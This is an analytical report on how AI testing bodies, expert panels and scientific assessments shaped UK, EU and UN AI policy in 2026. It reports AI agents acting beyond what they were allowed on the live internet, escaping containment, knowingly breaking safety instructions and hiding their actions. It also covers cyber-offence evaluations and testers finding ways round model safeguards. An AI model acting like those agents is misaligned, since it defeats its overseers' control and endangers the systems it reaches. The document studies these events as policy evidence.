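Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute tested its hacking skills in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, which are harder, it has to carry out a long chain of steps in a simulated network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The following month, the institute tested a newer version, which completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

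The first tests had a quick, documented effect. On 15 April the cabinet minister Liz Kendall sent business leaders an open letter quoting the institute's judgement that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed" (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). But the letter imposed no duties. It told companies to take the same steps they would take against ordinary cyberattacks, such as discussing security at board level and getting certified under an existing government scheme (techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). Kendall also mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but Mythos did not prompt it because it was already on its way.

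Computer Weekly and techUK both reported that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's estimate was about hacking tasks, but readers could take these reports to mean that AI was improving that fast at everything.

A harder test in December went much the same way. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called "Zero Energy". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in just over five hours the first time the testers used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and the testers used models without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, so the result doesn't show that the public version could do this to a real company. The institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling",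 because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

The NCSC responded by urging organisations to act at once. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that organisations should disconnect any system that didn't need to be online. He added that this advice was more urgent than before, but not new (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). OpenAI had released the model two weeks before the institute published the result.

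### Agents on the live internet

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The closest thing to a government response came on 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the culture department, the NCSC and the institute would jointly develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. He promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

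The announcement covers the same subject as the institute's August report, but the report's influence on it has not been shown. Narayan had better-known incidents to respond to, and the one he described at length was an OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian government website (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). When a Commons committee wrote to him about AI safety on 4 September, it first raised the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government would probably have announced something similar without the institute's report.

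The promised changes to the bill were also less definite than they sounded. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed out that ministers had only said they would consider or explore them. She saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and noted that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). At the end of November the government named one amendment it would propose, a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services. The announcement contained nothing on loss of control. A clause on that subject would offer the first real chance to compare the AI Security Institute's research with the wording of a statute.

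### A letter to the prime minister

The institute's most visible effect came from a four-page letter it wrote on 29 November to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The institute said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. On 30 November Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs, and he published it that afternoon. He then set out four principles for an international agreement, covering human control, transparency, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and gave the institute the job of publishing proposed international standards.

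Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute", as well as from talks with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That documents the institute's influence on the statement, but not how much of it was due to the letter, which arrived only a day earlier. Burnham had already said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. He had also spoken to the institute's staff in the days before, and those conversations, which left no public record, may have mattered more.

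An attack the week before also influenced Burnham. He said AI tools had enabled it, and it forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

News coverage did not fully convey the institute's caution. After quoting the letter on AI systems that build better AI without human involvement, Burnham said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributed those words to the letter. The transcript shows they were Burnham's own, and the passage he had just read called the outlook "highly uncertain".

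### Compared with CAISI

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80–90 million a year, before the new Budget money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | About 200 | Less than a third as many |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Publication | Publishes evaluations, some after the model's release | Officials stopped it in June 2026 |
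| Power over developers | None | None |
| Best-documented effect on government | Ministerial letters, security advice and the prime minister's statement | None shown |

The United States could force Anthropic's models offline in June, but apparently made little use of its own testers. The British government listens to its testers but has no comparable power over the companies, especially since most of them are American.

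Britain's access to models also depends on Washington. In September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with British testers until Americans had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Narayan lobbied against the request, and by 12 October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. CAISI may have a smaller budget than the institute, but no foreign government can block its access to the leading American models.

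### Does it mainly change safeguards?

The institute's effect on AI companies may be larger than its effect on policy. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have listed some of its discoveries in their safety documents. Weiss would have expected this, because the decision to fix a particular weakness is narrow and technical, and the engineers who receive the finding can act on it without a minister's approval.

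But a list of weaknesses doesn't show that the company fixed them. A member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including some that could have given users instructions for producing dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic had released the model "regardless" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. Anthropic may have fixed those weaknesses before the launch, but Amazon reported another way round Fable's safeguards two days after it.

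The institute has probably influenced companies' safeguards, since its testers had access at the right moment and the companies acknowledge the findings. Proving that the findings led to changes would require a record of what each company altered and why, and most of that is confidential.

### Whether it should have legal powers

The government's position, as Narayan told Parliament in April, is that existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it, and that the institute should supply evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In principle, the institute's findings could reach binding rules through those regulators without a new law. In May the government said the institute's research "continues to inform UK policymaking", but it gave no example of a rule the research had informed (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

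The best argument for leaving the institute without regulatory powers is that companies are more open with it when it cannot fine them or stop a launch. They give it unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. If it had either power, a sensible company would let its lawyers decide what to share and would share no more than the law required. The institute might also find it harder to recruit researchers who don't want to be inspectors. So far the approach has given it early access to several of the most capable models in the world without an act of Parliament.

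Critics reply that voluntary cooperation fails when it is needed most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, credits this cooperation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) with making the institute's work possible, but says it does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The interruption in September supports the point about access, although a British law would not have bound the White House. A rule against selling untested models in Britain would have given the companies a reason to resist Trump's request, or to release their models in Britain later than elsewhere.

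The committee proposes keeping the institute as it is and creating a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training and block releases. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session (Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Ministers would use the institute's evidence to decide which risks are acceptable. This would only partly solve the problem of trust, because companies would know that anything they showed the institute might reach the regulator.

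One possible compromise is to model the institute on Britain's air accident investigators, who can demand evidence but don't punish airlines, and whose reports are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. With a legal right to test models and no say over penalties, the institute would no longer depend on goodwill but would keep some of the present openness. Burnham's statement of 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report, included neither this arrangement nor a frontier AI bill, though Narayan had said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

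## How did independent experts shape the EU AI Act and its code of practice?

The European Union already has the kind of binding law on frontier models that Britain has put off. Outside experts had little visible effect on the part of the AI Act that covers these models, and France, Germany and Italy forced cuts to it in the last weeks of negotiation. Experts had much more influence afterwards, because the Act left many details to a code of practice written by independent researchers. They restored a form of outside testing that negotiators had removed from the law.

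### From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 agreement

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Commission's explanatory memorandum traced those requirements to ethics guidelines that its High-Level Expert Group on AI had published in 2019, which cover the same subjects. But not all of the group's members were disinterested scholars. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, calls the expert group "dominated by industry representatives".

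A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the proposal did not cover such models. *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Peking University, uses process tracing to follow how the rules for them entered the text and changed. The table draws on this thesis. The Council presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the state holding it writes the compromise texts.

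| Version | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Council, November 2021 (Slovenia) | The Act applies only if the model has a purpose the Act regulates or becomes part of a system it covers |
| Council, June 2022 (France) | Models must meet some high-risk requirements, unless the provider's instructions rule out all high-risk uses |
| Council, December 2022 (Czechia) | The Commission will settle the requirements later, within 18 months of the Act taking effect |
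| Parliament, June 2023 | "Foundation models" get their own duties on testing, data and documentation, and ruling out high-risk uses no longer earns an exemption |
| Final agreement, December 2023 | All models get transparency duties, those with "systemic risk" get more, and many open-source models get an exemption |

The French text drew immediate opposition. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that some high-risk requirements were unworkable for a general-purpose model, and industry associations in several countries objected in September. Late that month the Czech presidency postponed the detailed rules. A US government paper in October and a letter from Microsoft and 22 other companies and research institutes in November made similar arguments, but too late to have caused the delay.

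The signatories of the November letter relied partly on a reasonable technical argument, that nobody can apply a high-risk requirement effectively without knowing what a tool will be used for. Research institutes were therefore on both sides of this dispute. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, also opposed putting the duties on developers, because it feared the effect on small companies.

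ChatGPT changed the politics of the Act. Members of the European Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about it in March 2023 alone, but still adopted the strictest version three months later. Two features of that version resemble researchers' proposals. The first is the "foundation model" category. A Stanford team that included Rishi Bommasani, later an author of the California report, had recently coined the term, so the team probably influenced Parliament's category. The second is the removal of an exemption for developers who used a standard disclaimer. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, had published a brief in April 2023, with more than 50 signatories, which said that developers should not be able to escape responsibility this way. No record connects the brief to the members who drafted Parliament's text, and they may have reached the same view themselves, so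 its influence has not been shown.

Parliament's vote also shows that campaigners can misjudge the influence of lobbying. In February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the companies' lobbying had "generated the desired results", because both institutions had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. By June, Parliament had decided the question against the companies' wishes.

### The last six months

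European start-ups then lobbied more successfully than the American companies had. Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as a shareholder and head of public affairs. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met members of the German government 12 times between June and November. On 9 November France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead.

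The Act was at risk, with a final negotiating session due in December and European elections the next year. The Commission offered a compromise, and the resulting deal kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for models above a very high computing-power threshold. 王 believes that only GPT-4 was above it at the time. The negotiators weakened or dropped most of Parliament's stronger demands, including outside audits, and returned to the older term "general-purpose AI".

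王 tested whether the start-ups succeeded because they had better access, better arguments or more credible technical information. Their arguments were much the same as those of the American companies, mainly that strict rules would hurt European competitiveness. They also supplied less technical detail than Google or OpenAI, which had been sending the Commission papers for months. The remaining explanation is access to their own governments, and perhaps the trust that ministers place in a national champion. If this is right, technical evidence did not decide the most important argument over the Act.

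The explanation based on access is less certain because public registers cover meetings with members of the European Parliament and senior Commission officials but mostly omit contacts with national ministers. American companies may have had more such contacts than the thesis found. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed amendments, and technology executives met heads of state before the negotiating sessions.

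Parliament's June text was much closer to what AI Now's signatories wanted than the final one, but the final text was still a large gain for researchers compared with the 2021 proposal or the voluntary codes that the three governments wanted. Developers of the most capable models must now evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

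### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act describes these duties in only a few lines. It required the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, to have a code of practice ready by May 2025 that would set them out in detail. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law.

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risk, technical safeguards, and risk management inside companies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on safeguards, and Bommasani was a vice-chair for transparency. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote them. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code was published on 10 July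 2025, two months late.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; large-scale discrimination | The first four | The same four, plus a duty to look for others |
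| Outside evaluation before release | Independent expert assessment, in general terms | Required, with exceptions | Required, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |

Civil-society groups objected when the third draft moved discrimination to an optional list of risks. So did several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They feared that developers could now ignore risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The chairs had a legal argument for the change, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. The final code partly reversed the change by making developers check for risks to fundamental rights, among others, before deciding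 which risks are systemic.

Automated AI research attracted less attention when it lost its separate entry. The final code still names it, but only as one of many capabilities that developers should consider when looking for risks. After the arguments about self-improving AI in autumn 2026, that choice looks more important than it did at the time.

The expert chairs kept the code's requirement for outside evaluation despite an industry objection. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the trade association that fought SB 53, complained that legislators had already rejected mandatory outside assessment when they negotiated the Act. The complaint was fair, since the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only as one option. The code therefore goes further on this subject than the law it interprets.

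The exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator addresses the shortage of qualified testers that also worried California's legislators. A company could abuse it by making little effort to find an evaluator, so its effect depends largely on how the AI Office interprets it.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice, so they shaped its text directly, but this doesn't show how much the code changes what companies do. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

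Parts of the code are also vague enough to need further expert work. For example, it requires developers to say who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published a study on how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which draws on other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist.

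The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, the last of which had been the experts' most disputed addition to the code. The code probably influenced these requests, since they cover the same subjects and the office that sent them also oversaw the code's drafting. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) seems to have merged the two sets of requests, reporting that the Commission was reviewing safety measures at more than 30 companies.

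### The charge of capture

Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the Act in 2023, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures measure access, not influence, and Parliament adopted its strictest text in the middle of that year. The imbalance still matters because businesses preferred laxer rules than other groups did, although every type of group in the 2020 consultation supported some regulation (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024, *AI regulation in the European Union*).

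The charge resurfaced during the drafting of the code. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaigners saw this as privileged access.

Developers respond that they know better than anyone which requirements are technically possible, and Google's and Microsoft's papers made detailed suggestions. The start-ups also argued about competition, presenting themselves as opponents of Big Tech. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in November 2023 that he only wanted rules that did not give an unfair advantage to the incumbents, none of which were European. Small companies do find compliance harder, but the duties Mistral opposed would also have applied to the American companies, so its success helped them too.

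The Commission has mostly responded by defending the strength of the rules. In May 2023, after Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe, Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, said the rules were not negotiable. Seven months later, the Commission helped broker the compromise that relaxed them. When enforcement began in 2026, Virkkunen called the Act a "clear, risk-based and durable framework", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

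The Commission's use of independent experts is its better answer to the charge that companies captured the process. Companies objected to outside evaluation and did not get their way, which would be hard to explain if they had controlled the drafting. The charge best fits the December 2023 negotiations, where the pressure came mainly through national governments.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

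The Act also gives independent researchers a formal role in enforcement. A scientific panel advises the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them. Its members serve for two years and can't work for a developer or have a contract with one (Agence Europe, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). They must publish their interests.

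The scientific panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial guide, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself, request changes or place the developer under the stricter rules, but it doesn't have to do any of these.

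The panel also has a weaker power. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

The duties on developers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them fully. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that officials planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, when ten of the twelve months had passed. Anthropic had announced Mythos, the most worrying model of that year, in April, before there was a panel to warn the Commission about it.

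No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The panel publishes its opinions but protects confidential business information, so it could have sent one in secret, though nothing in the Commission's account of the panel's work suggests that it did. The panel also had less reason to send one, because by the time it was working smoothly, the AI Office could investigate on its own authority and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were widely known. An alert would be more useful if the panel spotted a danger that the Commission had missed or did not want to pursue.

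The panel has had a smaller but documented effect. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed questions to formal requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, and it might well have sent the requests anyway. Even so, this is one of the few times independent researchers have helped decide what a regulator that can impose fines asks a frontier developer.

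Four of the 60 members on the European Commission's list helped lead the drafting of the code: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know what each clause was meant to achieve, which is useful to an office that has to interpret it. They may also be slow to tell the office that a clause isn't working.

### What the omnibus delayed

The next change to the Act came from a campaign to simplify EU law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. Most of those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028, a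 year later than planned. The omnibus also added bans on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material, from December 2026. It did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

The evidence that contributed to the delay was about whether anyone was ready. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would follow were behind schedule, and many member states had not set up their enforcement authorities. The Commission's proposal tied the start of the rules to the completion of the standards, but no later than the two dates. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed.

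*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which has "evidence-based" in its subtitle, draws on interviews with 15 companies and civil-society groups in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. Companies supported the Act's aims but complained of overlapping duties, unclear classifications and too little time. Civil-society groups warned against reopening the law. The study discusses postponing the high-risk rules, but its preface already refers to the Commission's proposal, so the finished report cannot have prompted that proposal. The German AI Association, which had lobbied against the rules for foundation models in 2023, supported the work and gave the researchers access to its networks. The interviews are a fair record of how companies experienced the law, but they don't measure how high-risk systems affect the people they assess.

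The argument in Parliament soon followed party lines. In *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that centrist and conservative members wanted to exempt industrial uses of AI altogether, while progressive members wanted stronger enforcement and tried to remove most of the Commission's changes. The case for delay did not rest on any finding that high-risk systems were safer than legislators had thought in 2023.

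## Do international scientific reports change national rules?

The two main international assessments of AI risk go to many governments at once, and ministers have praised them, but in the cases below no official names a national rule that changed because of them. Governments commissioned one of them, the International AI Safety Report, at a summit in 2023. The other comes from a scientific panel that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safeguards group for the EU's code of practice, leads both.

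### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The countries at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Each came out shortly before another summit, to give the governments attending a common account of the science. Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions, and the later one, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

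Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in the second edition. More than 30 writers draft the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the second edition. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to accept. The UK AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat.

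For the second edition, 29 countries nominated panel members, as did the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 countries included China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A legislator could quote that passage to argue for acting now or for waiting.

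### What officials have done with it

A report without recommendations is hard to trace into law, so statements by officials are the most useful evidence.

Two ministers wrote forewords to the second edition. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders" but named no policy that it had informed. He also restated Britain's commitment to international partnerships and to its own AI Security Institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, highlighted its treatment of model evaluations and of "if-then" commitments, in which developers promise extra safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. He added that fair access to computing power and data was also essential. Access is more India's concern than the report's, because the writers had narrowed the second edition to risks from the most advanced systems.

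The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names the Australian panel member and repeats that the report makes no policy recommendations. The page shows that the department circulated the report, but not that anyone relied on it.

None of these three cases shows instrumental use. They don't meet even the lowest grade of proof, unshown influence, because no decision followed that could be compared with the report. The forewords look like symbolic use in Knorr's sense, since each minister restated what his government already wanted.

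Ideas from the International AI Safety Report may have spread more through its writers than through citations. Rishi Bommasani helped write both full editions, co-wrote California's report on frontier AI and was a vice-chair for the EU code. Bengio reviewed the California draft. The first edition came out two months before that draft, so it could have influenced it. But these people would have known the same research without the international report, so its influence on the California report and the EU code remains unproven.

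The second edition came too late to affect either the code or SB 53. Instead, it reports that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). Their terms last three years. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. An earlier UN advisory body, which Secretary-General António Guterres created in 2023, included technology executives and government officials (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*).

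The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. It covers seven fields, including education, human rights and culture, and its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). The panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

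Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The panel still went slightly further than Bengio's other team by urging governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). Guterres was blunter, telling governments, "Do not wait."

The panel's first audience was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN members had agreed in 2024 to create. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The main product was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia.

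The summary and the panel's report agree on one important point, that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can govern AI. The chairs saw emerging agreement on this (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But the panel probably had little to do with that agreement. In written submissions in the months before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Governments seem to have arrived with the priority that the summary records, so the panel's influence on it has not been shown.

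Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, acknowledged that the UN can do little quickly, calling agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) similarly describes how including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement on anything substantial harder. A second dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, where the next chairs are expected to look for common understandings on priority subjects.

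### A brief on the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, as an unedited advance version. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), draws the obvious lesson that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a reason for confidence.

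The panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that "current firewalls are 'unraveling'". A firewall is one particular security device, so a minister who read only the news agency's version might conclude that better network security would fix the problem. The panel's more serious concern was that future agents might understand safeguards and plan around them.

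On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human "direction, insight and control". They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The declaration addresses the same danger as the brief, but nobody has shown that the brief influenced it. Governments normally settle such texts beforehand, and the signatories are not known to have seen a draft of the brief. The declaration is also not a national rule.

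### Company heads at the Security Council

Two days after the brief, the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, Bengio also spoke, telling the council that "the dangers are real and imminent", which sounds more certain than his panel's brief.

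The executives could ask for particular policies, which the scientific reports mostly avoid doing. Amodei called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). An OpenAI executive had said beforehand that Altman would seek shared benchmarks for measuring models' capabilities and the quality of companies' safeguards. These requests are specific enough to compare with a later agreement, but they come from companies that would be subject to the rules.

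The council can impose binding duties on states, so it was formally the most powerful audience of the year. But the United States can veto any resolution, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same meeting that the administration opposed a global regulatory body. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

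The United States and China agreed that week on a channel for AI incidents. They had been discussing a notification system before the council met, so the idea cannot have come from the briefing.

### What the climate panel does differently

Scientific reports have sometimes had more influence on governments. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how governments and organisations nominate experts for the IPCC, and a bureau of scientists selects the authors. The authors seek agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may set out rival interpretations.

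Each government then edits the Summary for Policymakers line by line, a step that neither AI report has. The scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Governments are not supposed to reopen the endorsed text in UN climate negotiations, which gives it what one study calls "perceived binding force".

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
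| How governments take part | They nominate authors and approve the summary | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Their General Assembly set it up; members serve independently |
| Who controls the final text | Scientists and governments together, for the summary | The writers | The members |
| Policy advice | Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive | No specific recommendations | General calls for cooperation and expertise |
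| Pace | A full assessment about every five years | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own officials accepted the wording. Bommasani notes that the IPCC's assessments have been closely tied to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But the treaties had many other causes, and the procedure did not make governments cut emissions as fast as the science suggested.

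For AI, line-by-line government approval has the drawbacks of taking years and favouring findings everyone can agree on. Critics of the IPCC say its search for consensus leads it to play down extreme possibilities, and Bommasani notes that extreme risks are also where AI experts disagree most. A summary that had to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments might cover unequal access to AI at length and include very little about loss of control. On the other hand, a government that wanted to remove a well-supported sentence would have to object to it in front of the scientists, whereas now it can ignore the report.

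### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani proposed that AI researchers should build consensus themselves through the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the field's leading conference. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and working out what experts agree on. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but thought in 2025 that nobody was working out what experts agree on.

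He suggested three trials: a standing working group to lead discussions through the year, a special track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after. He chose two test subjects that matter directly to law. The first is which model evaluations experts trust. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what those are. The second is how to set the thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

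He expected colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replied that his topics depend more on technical expertise than on ideology, and that climate scientists had also started out divided. Researchers who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For instance, the first edition of the International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that the risks of releasing models openly should be judged by how much they add to existing dangers.

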